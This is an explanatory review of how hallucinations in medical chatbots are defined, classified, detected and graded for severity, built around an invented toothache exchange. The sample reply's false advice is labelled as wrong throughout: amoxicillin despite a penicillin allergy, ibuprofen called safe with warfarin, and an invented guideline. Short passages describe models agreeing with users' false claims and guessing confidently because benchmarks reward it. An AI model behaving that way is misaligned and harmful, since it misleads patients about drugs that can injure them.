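# Hallucinations in medical chatbots: how they are classified and how they are detected

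## What counts as a hallucination in a medical conversation?

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false, invented, or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer health questions on a very large scale. Much of this use is patient-facing, meaning that patients or the public read the replies without a clinician reading them first. A pharmacist will probably recognize a wrong drug interaction in a reply, but a patient usually cannot, because it is written as confidently as the correct statements around it.

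Researchers agree that hallucination is a real problem, but not on what counts as one. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, report no consensus on the term or its working definition, which makes it hard to compare findings across studies.

Consider an invented exchange. A woman tells a chatbot early in a conversation that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and that she is allergic to penicillin. Several messages later she asks what to do about a painful tooth. The reply contains four statements:

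- S1: As she has no allergies, amoxicillin is the usual antibiotic.
- S2: Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.
- S3: A guideline recommends this treatment. (The reply names the body behind the guideline, and no such body exists.)
- S4: A dentist should see the tooth soon.

Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so S1 could cause an allergic reaction. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. S4 is sound. The reply also leaves out the signs that she needs emergency care, such as swelling that spreads toward the eye or neck, or trouble breathing or swallowing.

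### Why models produce confident falsehoods

An LLM writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide the training behind those probabilities into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and good answers, and finally adjust it toward the answers that human raters prefer. Each stage favors plausible text. Unless the developer adds a search tool, the model writes its reply without checking statements against anything outside itself and the conversation.

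Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident falsehoods to pre-training and to how developers grade models afterwards. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that rarely appeared in its training data.

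Their general argument goes through an easier task, sorting candidate statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter: label as valid every statement to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must then also put a good deal of probability on erroneous statements. Kalai and colleagues prove the bound

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

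where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from actual frequencies. Both corrections tend to be small. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and pre-training itself pushes δ toward zero. The bound holds even if the training text contains no mistakes at all. For patternless facts it gives a rule of thumb: if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Medicine has its share of rarely stated facts. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, writing from the US Food and Drug Administration, class it with law among the fields where rare events are critical.

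Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know," but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gives partial credit. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of success earns 0.1 points on average and an admission of ignorance earns nothing, so a model that always guesses scores higher. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 9(1−p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.9. The situation of the woman with the toothache is much closer to this second scheme, because a wrong answer about warfarin can harm her far more than advice to ask a pharmacist.

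This account fits S2 and S3 well, but it fits S1 less well because the missing fact was in the conversation. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors of that sort to the model being poor at the task. When they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counted correctly.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Granstedt and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully remove it from systems built on neural networks. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system never hallucinates if it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise says "I don't know." Their counterexample is correct, but such a system would be of little use to patients.

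### True to the conversation, or true to the world

The older definitions come from tasks with a source text, such as translation and summarization. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the source document, from extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not directly infer from it. The paper reports hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong, so a lack of support in the source was a good sign that a claim in a summary was false.

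A reply to a question is different because it has to add something to what the patient wrote. S4 is the best sentence in the reply, but it is extrinsic by the 2020 definition because its content appears nowhere in the woman's messages. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on models trained to detect hallucinations, exempts tasks that seek new information and counts unsupported additions as hallucinations only where the task demands strict adherence to a given text.

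As chatbots took over from summarizers, researchers began judging output against facts about the world as well as the source. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji and colleagues (2022) use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. Huang and colleagues use these terms to name two types of hallucination. Factuality hallucinations contradict known facts or are outright fabrications. Faithfulness hallucinations are inconsistent with the user's instructions, the context, or the reply's own logic.

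In a medical conversation, the two standards correspond to two kinds of error. A factual error is a statement that conflicts with established medical knowledge, such as S2. A faithfulness error is a statement that conflicts with, or adds to, the information in the conversation or patient record, such as S1. If the reply had mentioned diabetes, which the woman never brought up, that would also be a faithfulness error. S3 is an invention, which Huang and colleagues would classify under factuality. S1 contains a correct general fact, that amoxicillin is a common choice for dental infections, so a check against medical textbooks alone could miss the error.

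*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination and factuality should be treated separately. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the input. Suppose a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is out of date, but it is not a hallucination under these definitions because it is consistent with the training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a document places the 2024 games on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

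Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality so that developers can track each one. Teaching a model to abstain reduces hallucination without adding any knowledge, while giving it fresh documents improves factuality. Their definition works poorly for patients, however. It accepts support from any part of the training data, so S2 would not count as a hallucination if a single careless web page had called ibuprofen safe with warfarin. The patient cannot inspect the training data, and the bleeding risk is the same whether or not it contains that page.

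In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) treat these disagreements as different choices within one definition. They argue that every definition assumes a reference that determines what is true, a view (the part of the reference the model can see), and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Together, these determine whether each claim in a reply (a single statement extracted so that it stands alone) is true, false or unknown. A reply contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

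A sensible reference for the toothache example has two parts: the woman's own statements and medical record, which show her allergies and current medicines, and drug references and guidelines, which show which medicines are safe together. Checked against these, S1 and S2 are both false, but for different reasons.

Studies differ over the "unknown" value. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, an empirical study of medical text from LLMs, defines hallucination as output that the source materials do not support.

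Liu and colleagues would mark such a claim unknown and would not automatically call it a hallucination. The label depends on the reference used to check the claim. S3, for example, is false when checked against a complete register of guideline bodies, but only unsupported when checked against a few textbook pages that don't mention the body.

Clinical studies often combine the two standards. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* counts a recommendation or rationale as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with current clinical guidelines or contradicts the case data. This definition covers S1 and S2, but it covers S3 only if the reviewers treat a made-up authority as a breach of the real guidelines.

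### Definitions that look at consequences

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts output as a medical hallucination only if it is factually wrong, illogical, or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence "in ways that could alter clinical decisions." This definition excludes a wrong date for the discovery of warfarin but includes faulty reasoning, even when each separate fact is right. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier medical definition that also included "misleading" information, and interprets that definition as going beyond factuality to possible harm.

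The condition keeps attention on what matters in a clinic, but someone has to judge what could alter a decision. In a patient-facing chat, the patient may be the one deciding, for example whether to take ibuprofen at home, so a reviewer who considers only doctors' decisions will undercount hallucinations.

Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible error. They don't require harm, but use it to separate impactful hallucinations from benign ones, and they warn that a benign one can become impactful if someone later relies on it for care. Whether an error is plausible depends on the reader. S2 is a clear example of an error that is obvious to a doctor but may fool a patient. S1 may be the reverse, since the woman knows she has an allergy, while a doctor without her record might see nothing odd. But she may not know that amoxicillin is a penicillin. The table applies the definitions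 to the reply, with the woman as the reader.

| Part of the reply | Contradicts the conversation (intrinsic) | Adds to the conversation (extrinsic, 2020 sense) | Wrong about the world (factuality) | Kim and colleagues | Granstedt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: no allergies, so amoxicillin | Yes | In part | No | Yes | If she misses it |
| S2: ibuprofen safe with warfarin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
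| S3: invented guideline | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it sways her choice | Yes |
| S4: see a dentist soon | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Emergency signs left out | No | No | No | No | No |

### Omissions, old advice, poor judgment and agreement

The omission in the bottom row of the table may be the most dangerous fault in the reply. An omission is information the patient needed but the reply left out, so a method that checks statements one by one cannot detect it. Xu and colleagues count omission as a kind of faithfulness hallucination only when a task calls for a complete account of the input and the output drops part of it. A summary of the woman's conversation that left out warfarin would qualify. The emergency signs were never in the conversation, so leaving them out of the reply is not a hallucination even under this wider definition.

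The definitions differ more on outdated advice. Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination when the training data support it, while Kim and colleagues include outdated references among their categories. For the patient, advice that contradicts current guidance is a factual error, even if it was well accepted when the model's training data were new.

Liu and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from planning errors, in which a system has the facts right but makes a poor choice. Suppose the reply had given every fact correctly and then suggested waiting a month to see a dentist. That would be bad advice, and whether it was also false would depend on the reference used to check it. If a guideline set a shorter time limit, the advice would also be a factual error. Kim and colleagues count inappropriate treatment plans as medical hallucinations, so a study that uses their definition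 will include cases that Liu and colleagues would leave out.

A reply can also go wrong by agreeing with the user. If the woman had written that ibuprofen must be safe with warfarin because her neighbor takes both, a reply that agreed would contain the same false statement as S2, though the cause would be different. Agreement can also do harm without a false statement, as when a reply praises her plan to wait and see.

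Liu and colleagues do not count "incentive or reward errors" as hallucinations. These are errors where training has led a model to sound confident despite its uncertainty. But Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination to such incentives. Liu and colleagues' formal test considers only whether a claim is false, so it does not distinguish these errors from others. That seems right for a patient-facing chat, since nobody reading S2 can tell what caused the error.

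### The quarrel over the word

Pilgram and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to work on turning low-resolution pictures into high-resolution ones, where it meant the useful ability to fill in a face with detail that the input lacked. It took on its present, unfavorable sense with language models. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, attributes the term's use for chatbots to a *New York Times* article of February 2023, but Maynez and colleagues were already using it for machine-written summaries in 2020.

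In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. Kalai and colleagues note this difference from human experience. AuntMinnie reports an exchange of letters in which Thornton discussed "confabulation" as the term for fabricated statements that are usually logical in form, such as citations of non-existent references. Brender agreed that "hallucination" is stigmatizing and "should be abandoned." Confabulation describes S3 very well but S1 less well, because the fault in S1 is a contradiction of something the patient said.

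In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that "hallucination" wrongly suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and fails. They prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to the truth. The term has some force as a warning to users, but it does not help as a category for detection, because the same indifference would lie behind both S2 and S4, and a detector has to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues reply to those who want to replace "hallucination" that the word is too entrenched, which usage so far supports, and that stating the reference for truth matters more than the label.

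### How researchers score a detector

A detector is any procedure that flags some replies as containing a hallucination and passes the rest. In a hypothetical example, physicians read 100 replies and find hallucinations in 20, and a detector then checks the same 100.

| | Reply contains a hallucination | Reply is good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Detector passes it | 5 | 70 | 75 |
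| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of bad replies that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of good replies that it does not flag, here 70 of 80, or 87.5%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are bad, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.67 here, and it is low if either one is low.

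Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. For the good replies, precision is 70 of 75 and recall is 70 of 80, which gives an F1 of 0.90. Averaging this with the F1 for the other class gives a macro-F1 of about 0.78. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 85%. A useless detector can still have high accuracy. One that never flagged anything would score 80% on these replies, but its sensitivity would be zero and its macro-F1 would be 0.44.

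The unit of counting matters too. The toothache reply is one bad reply, or three bad statements out of four.

Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are in the test set. Xu and colleagues used 2,248 samples, half hallucinated and half correct. On such an even split, the detector in the table would have a precision of 86%. If the same 20 bad replies were mixed with 800 good ones, it would raise 100 false alarms alongside its 15 correct flags, and its precision would drop to 13%, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

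## How do researchers classify medical hallucinations?

Researchers sort hallucinations into categories so they can see which kinds of error a detector misses. Its overall sensitivity does not show this. For example, one detector might catch every invented guideline but miss every answer that overlooks an allergy, while another does the reverse. On a test set with equal numbers of both errors, the two would have the same sensitivity, but the second would be much safer for a patient with an allergy.

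Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of medical hallucinations or a single set of categories for them. Heydari and Alavi reviewed 21 sources, only five of them empirical, and could not pool the results because the sources differed too much. Much of the variation between classification schemes comes from researchers sorting hallucinations by different criteria.

### Five schemes and what they sort by

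The most detailed of the five comes from Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, an earlier version of their paper with a looser definition, "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content." Drawing on previous studies of LLM errors in medicine, they group hallucinations by cause and by how they show up in the text. Their five clusters contain twelve finer types:

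- Factual errors: wrong facts, plausible inventions such as a drug that does not exist, and statements that conflict with what the user supplied.
- Outdated references: facts or guidelines that the model recalls wrongly, or that newer ones have replaced.
- Spurious correlations: stereotypes from the training data, mistakes in combining text with images or test results, and mixtures of unrelated facts, such as advice to put insulin on a diabetic patient's infected skin.
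- Fabricated sources or guidelines: invented or misread research, and invented steps in a medical procedure.
- Incomplete reasoning: faulty explanations, diagnoses and treatment decisions.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, sort hallucinations into seven categories so that a separate AI agent can check for each. Their detector is part of DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic), a set of AI agents that search health chatbots for faults. The categories are false or outdated medical facts; wrong or invented citations; faulty reasoning; neglect, distortion or invention of details the user gave; unsafe recommendations; failure to follow instructions; and other inaccuracies, such as confusing gender with biological sex. Each checker's instructions include ten examples of its kind of error. A coordinating agent runs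 the fact and safety checkers on every reply and the others when the reply seems to need them.

Two benchmarks with almost the same name use shorter lists. Their hallucinations are errors that researchers asked a model to write. *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors by what the answer conflicts with, using categories from a general survey of hallucination. An answer can conflict with the user's question (input-conflicting), with itself (context-conflicting) or with known facts (fact-conflicting). "Context" here means the answer itself, whereas most other researchers use the word for the information the user supplied. The benchmark has 2,077 health questions with answers by GPT-3.5. About a quarter of the answers contain no hallucination, and the rest divide almost equally among the three types.

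*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a different general scheme and keeps only errors that a model can write convincingly. It drops vagueness, parroting and overgeneralization, and uses four categories: misreading the question, giving incomplete information, naming the wrong biological mechanism, and fabricating evidence. Its 10,000 questions come from PubMedQA, a dataset built on biomedical research papers. Qwen2.5-14B, the model that wrote the wrong answers, also selected the category for each one. Misreading the question made up 76% of the benchmark, and fabricated evidence made up 0.5%, or about 50 answers. Because these shares come from one model that was asked to write wrong answers, they do not show how often chatbots make each error in use.

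In *Beyond the Factual vs. Hallucinatory Dichotomy*, Afroogh, Poreesmaiel and Jiao (2025) object to classifying statements as simply true or hallucinated, because medical knowledge changes. They sort responses by whether anyone can verify them yet, using three categories: currently verifiable, tentatively examinable and predictive. A claim about a drug still in trials would presumably be tentatively examinable, and a forecast of when a patient's toothache will stop would be predictive.

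| Scheme | What it sorts by | Categories | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Cause and form together | Five clusters, twelve types | Earlier studies of medical LLM errors |
| Pan and colleagues (DAS) | The task of each checker | Seven | Built for a detector |
| Agarwal and colleagues (MedHalu) | What the answer conflicts with | Three | A general survey of hallucination |
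| Pandit and colleagues (MedHallu) | Ways to write a convincing wrong answer | Four | A general scheme, adapted to medicine |
| Afroogh and colleagues | Whether anyone can verify the statement yet | Three | A critique of the true/hallucinated split |

### The toothache reply under each scheme

The next table applies the five schemes to the toothache reply, which suggests amoxicillin despite the woman's penicillin allergy (S1) and calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin (S2).

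| Scheme | S1: overlooked allergy | S2: false drug advice | S3: invented guideline | Emergency signs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Factual errors | Factual errors or incomplete reasoning | Fabricated sources or outdated references | No clear place |
| Pan and colleagues | Neglected details and unsafe recommendation | False fact and unsafe recommendation | Invented citation | No clear place |
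| Agarwal and colleagues | Conflict with the input | Conflict with facts | Conflict with facts, at a stretch | No place |
| Pandit and colleagues | No place | Wrong mechanism, at a stretch | Fabricated evidence | Incomplete information |
| Afroogh and colleagues | Currently verifiable | Currently verifiable | Currently verifiable | No statement to place |

The schemes differ least on S3, since three of them have a category for invented evidence or sources. However, an invented guideline fits two of Kim and colleagues' clusters, because their example of an outdated reference is a model that quotes "2023 HPC guidelines", which they describe as "a non-existent or outdated protocol."

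The schemes differ most in how they classify S1, in which an answer overlooks a patient's allergy. Kim and colleagues describe a nearly identical case, in which a model prescribes amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. They class it as a factual error, alongside invented drugs, although the model may have every fact about amoxicillin right. Pan and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues class such errors as faithfulness errors, separate from factual ones. Agarwal and colleagues' MedHalu benchmark can contain few of them, however, because the questions in its two larger parts average about seven words and rarely describe a patient. Pandit and colleagues have no category for S1 because their questions concern research findings rather than individual patients.

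The three tiers of Afroogh and colleagues place S1, S2 and S3 in the same tier, since anyone with the right documents can check all three today. But a separate tier for predictions could stop a detector that flags every unsupported statement from also flagging honest forecasts.

### When one statement fits several boxes

Much of the overlap in the table comes from mixing cause, content and consequence in a single list. Among Kim and colleagues' types, "memory-based" and "bias-induced" name causes, "diagnostic" and "procedural" name the subject of the statement, and "decision-making" names the step in care that goes wrong. S2 is both a false statement about two drugs and a bad treatment decision, so both labels are correct. Kim and colleagues classify "CHF is primarily caused by lung infections" (CHF is congestive heart failure) as faulty reasoning, but a reader sees only a factual error.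 Cause labels are especially hard to apply because a reply seldom shows how the model went wrong.

*Med-HEAL* (2026) shows how much categories can overlap. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, answered 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries, and GPT-4o judged 348 of the answers wrong. GPT-4o then scored each wrong answer for three categories that match clusters in Kim and colleagues' scheme. It found factual errors in 98.0%, incomplete reasoning in 82.2% and fabricated sources in 5.2%. At least 80% of the wrong answers must therefore have received both of the first two labels, and the factual error label hardly separates the wrong answers because it applies to nearly all of them. *Med-HEAL* infers that the errors come mainly from failures to combine evidence across a patient's record. That may be right, but GPT-4o's labels on finished answers are weak evidence of what caused the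 errors.

The categories in DAS also overlap, because "unsafe recommendation" describes a consequence and most of the others describe content. Pan and colleagues found hallucinations in 68.7% of replies from models that reason step by step before answering, but their rates for just five of the seven categories add up to about 86%, so many replies must fall into more than one category. This overlap is tolerable in a safety system, because two checkers can both flag S2 without doing harm. It becomes a problem when a study reports the categories as shares of a whole.

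Agarwal and colleagues use the simplest classification, but their examples can still fit more than one type. In one, a model asked which foods cause most allergies names acidic fruit and then recommends eating fresh fruit. They rightly call this a self-contradiction, but the claim about acidic fruit is also false. Their prompt for models acting as detectors makes the types even harder to tell apart, because it defines an input-conflicting hallucination as an answer that "deviates from the correct answer", which describes every wrong answer in the benchmark.

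Other categories include answers that are poor but contain no false statements. Pandit and colleagues illustrate incomplete information with the answer "Penicillin kills bacteria" to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. Their example of a misread question asks whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer says, correctly, that the vitamin is water-soluble and supports the immune system. The misreading label may also describe the benchmark poorly, because the prompt used to generate answers asked for ones close in meaning to the correct answer, which irrelevant answers would not be.

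Kim and colleagues count stereotyped output as hallucination, giving the example "Patients of X background rarely develop condition Y." If that statement is false, it is already a factual error, and if it is true, the problem is using it to dismiss a patient's symptoms. Pan and colleagues handle bias better by testing it separately. They change the patient's described background and see whether the recommendation changes, which checking single statements could not show. However, they count failure to follow instructions as hallucination, so a correct answer would be classed as a hallucination if the user had asked for a short one and got a long one.

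Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, define hallucinations as convincing but factually incorrect responses, and then list thirteen types that include omission, overconfidence, failing to ask for needed information, and under-triage (advising a patient to wait when the condition needs attention). They drew the types from published studies and revised them after a panel of clinicians reviewed the list. It is a good inventory of what can go wrong in a medical reply, but several items need not involve a false statement. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) likewise counts errors of certainty, risk and urgency as factual errors. Patients need protection from all of these faults, but if they are all classified as hallucinations, a detector built to check facts will seem to fail at tasks it was never meant to do.

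### How well annotators agree

If a scheme is clear, two trained people should usually give the same error the same label. Kim and colleagues asked seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise to read LLM output about 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They could consult medical references, and the annotation tool gave them definitions and examples. However, they used a separate list of eleven labels, such as "Medication Unsupported", "Time Unsupported" and "Contradicted Fact", instead of the five clusters in the paper's main scheme, so the results are weak evidence of how clear that scheme is.

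Kim and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with an index based on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number of different labels they used between them. If one annotator chose labels A and B and another chose B and C, the index would be one third. The average over all pairs was 0.272 for the type of hallucination, so two annotators typically shared only about a quarter of the labels they used between them, although Kim and colleagues call this agreement moderate.

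In one example, the annotators disagreed about which faults to mark as well as what to call them. GPT-4o had put the events of a case in chronological order. The first annotator objected that the timeline left out stomach surgery six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis, and chose "Other Unsupported" because the list had no label for omissions. The second noted that the summary did not account for the timing of two doctor's visits and chose "Condition Unsupported." The third noted that findings from the clinic and the emergency department were in the wrong places and chose "Time Unsupported."

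Agarwal and colleagues report much higher agreement, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 when 30 people with degrees in health or medicine checked 500 of the answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers describe the figure as agreement between the experts and the benchmark's existing labels, so it does not measure agreement among the experts. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's detection test, in which medical experts reached a macro-F1 of only 0.70.

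For DAS, Pan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.638 for agreement between their detector and physicians on whether a reply contains a hallucination. This figure does not measure whether the detector chose the right one of its seven categories. When they replaced the GPT models in the detector with Claude models, kappa fell to 0.369.

Clinicians disagree even about whether a sentence contains a hallucination. In *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, pairs of clinicians marked the sentences they thought contained hallucinations. When one clinician's marks were used as the answer key for the other's, the F1 score was between 0.44 and 0.80, depending on the dataset. Each clinician marked only 2 to 32 sentences per dataset, so a few disagreements could change the score a lot. Still, clinicians who disagree about which sentences contain hallucinations are unlikely to agree on how to classify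 them.

### Why severity is a separate question

Two errors can belong to the same category but differ in severity, which is the harm that could result if someone acts on them. S2 and a wrong year for the invention of ibuprofen are both factual errors, but only S2 could hurt someone.

Kim and colleagues therefore had their annotators grade risk separately from type, on a scale they adapted from earlier work on clinical notes:

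| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No risk | No harm and no impact |
| 1 | Minor | Minimal impact on decisions |
| 2 | Significant | May affect decisions, but harm is unlikely |
| 3 | Considerable | Could lead to inappropriate decisions |
| 4 | Major | Harmful decisions are highly probable |
| 5 | Catastrophic | Could cause severe harm or death |

Annotators agreed slightly more on risk than on type, but agreement was still low, at 0.347. The scale may be part of the reason, because level 4 depends on how probable a harmful decision is and level 5 on how severe the harm could be. For S1, one annotator could reasonably choose 3 because, where amoxicillin requires a prescription, a dentist or pharmacist will probably ask about allergies before the woman takes any. Another could reasonably choose 5 because a severe allergic reaction can kill. For S2, there may be nobody to step in,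 since many countries sell ibuprofen without a prescription, and the scale, which was written around clinical decisions, does not account for this.

A hallucination's type gives some indication of its severity. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese hospital's evaluation of AI-drafted discharge summaries, found 19 hallucinations and classed an error as major if it affected diagnosis or management. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the twelve contextual errors. The numbers are very small, but both types included major and minor errors, so type alone did not determine severity.

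*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) shows that hallucination rates depend heavily on whether researchers count every hallucination or only those that could alter treatment. The researchers put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, and 45 of the questions contained a false premise, such as a bracket system that does not exist. Of the 500 replies, 89.8% contained a hallucination by the broadest count, but only 13.0% contained one that could alter treatment. Most of the other hallucinations were citations that the researchers could not verify. Rates for individual models ranged from 73% to 100% on the broad count, but only from 10% to 16% on the clinical one.

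However, their method assigns severity mainly by category, and they note that they chose the assignments themselves and that nobody outside the team has validated them. An invented treatment protocol counts as clinical, an invented appliance as a waste of time and money, and an unverifiable citation as an obstacle to checking. That ranking makes sense for an orthodontist, but a patient might follow bad advice because an official-sounding guideline seems to support it. Apart from a short list of superseded claims and a review of unsupported numbers, the rules for the clinical count apply only to questions with a false premise. They would miss a plain error about two real drugs, like S2, so the 13.0% may be too low even for these questions.

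In *Beyond Accuracy*, Doshi (2026) instead looks for risk-bearing language in patient-facing answers: treatment instructions, contraindications (reasons not to use a treatment), signals of urgency and the names of high-risk medicines. The advantage is that software can find such language without assessing whether the advice is right, but this also means the method cannot replace a check for errors. For example, S4 contains a signal of urgency even though its advice to see a dentist soon is sound.

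Judging severity is difficult for clinicians too. Farrow and colleagues inserted errors of their thirteen types into otherwise unchanged answers and asked 12 reviewers, five of them doctors, whether each error would change diagnosis or management. Two reviewers judged each of 117 cases. Reviewers answered yes in 80.3% of the reviews, but the two assigned to each case agreed in only 81 cases (69.2%). Two people who each said yes at random 80% of the time would agree in about 68%. Agreement was this close to chance partly because the researchers meant every inserted error to be serious, which left few harmless ones for reviewers to agree on. Even so, a single clinician's judgment of severity is an unreliable standard for scoring a detector.

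Pandit and colleagues grade errors on another scale, by how hard they are to detect. They showed three models each false answer beside the true one. An answer that fooled all three is hard, one that fooled two is medium, and one that fooled a single model is easy. The scale doesn't measure danger, and even an easy error can be dangerous, so a detector that does well on the easy tier may still miss the errors that matter most.

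### What a category tells the builder of a detector

Categories of hallucination are most useful when they identify what a detector must compare a claim with to check it. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) comes close to sorting errors this way. Its eight categories include contradictions of the patient's notes or test results, incorrect medical knowledge, and invalid conclusions from evidence that the model read correctly. A detector needs the conversation or record to find the first kind and a medical source to find the second. To find the third, it must look up the evidence and also judge whether the conclusion follows from it.

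Detecting other errors requires different references. A detector can find a self-contradiction by comparing parts of the reply. To find an omission, it needs a list of what a good reply should contain, such as a rubric that includes the emergency signs for a dental infection. To identify an invented source like S3, it needs a complete catalog of real sources. Allaf and Ozcan looked up citations in PubMed and CrossRef, two large publication databases, and warn that neither reliably covers clinical guidelines.

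*CuraView* (2026) compares machine-written clinical documents with the patient's record and sorts errors into seven types. Six mainly cover direct conflicts with the record. The seventh covers invented events, such as an appendectomy the patient never had. A detector can only mark these as suspicious, because the record contains nothing about them. A chat usually contains much less information about the patient than a hospital file, so it leaves more claims that a detector can neither confirm nor rule out.

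Categories that work well for clinicians can hide these differences. Farrow and colleagues' category "missed contraindication" covers both treatments that are wrong for the patient and drug combinations that interact. S1 and S2 both belong there, and a doctor would see them as the same kind of mistake, but a detector using only a drug reference can catch S2 and not S1.

Some errors can be detected only by checking both the conversation and a drug reference. S1 is fairly easy to catch because it claims that she has no allergies, which the conversation alone shows is false. If the reply had recommended amoxicillin without mentioning allergies, a detector would need the conversation to find that she is allergic to penicillin and the drug reference to find that amoxicillin is a penicillin. A detector that checked each claim against only one source would miss the danger.

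## Which errors arise from the conversation itself?

Tests made of single, well-formed questions miss several errors that can occur in a chat. Each time a patient sends a message, the software passes the whole conversation to the model, which continues the text. That text includes the patient's statements and the model's earlier replies, with nothing to mark which of them are true.

Errors can then arise through four mechanisms, and the woman with the toothache could meet any of them:

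- Accepting a false premise: she asks how often to take Dentrovane, a painkiller that does not exist, and the reply gives her a dose.
- Building on an earlier mistake: the chatbot has already called ibuprofen safe with warfarin, and when her pain gets worse it suggests taking more.
- Contradicting something said earlier: she mentioned her penicillin allergy at the start, and the reply says she has no allergies (S1).
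- Filling in missing facts: the reply calls a medicine safe "since your kidneys are healthy", although she never mentioned her kidneys.

The contradiction and the filled-in fact are faithfulness errors, so a detector can find them by comparing the reply with the conversation. The advice on Dentrovane and the extra ibuprofen are both consistent with the conversation, so a detector needs a drug reference to catch them.

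Even a contradiction can be hard to identify. If the woman writes later that she stopped taking warfarin last month, a reply based on her still taking it is consistent with her first message but contradicts her latest one. Methods that compare a reply with earlier turns must identify which statement is current.

In *DiaHalu*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had pairs of OpenAI models hold general, non-medical conversations of six to ten rounds. Annotators found hallucinations in 43% of the 1,103 conversations. The paper sorts these errors into five categories: non-factual statements; incoherence, meaning a conflict with the user's input, the context or the model's own words; irrelevance; overreliance, meaning too much trust in what the conversation contains; and reasoning errors. In one case of incoherence, a model says that a bus runs every day and later that it does not run on Saturdays.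 Incoherence made up 38% of the hallucinations in conversations about practical tasks like this one, compared with 17% in conversations about general knowledge.

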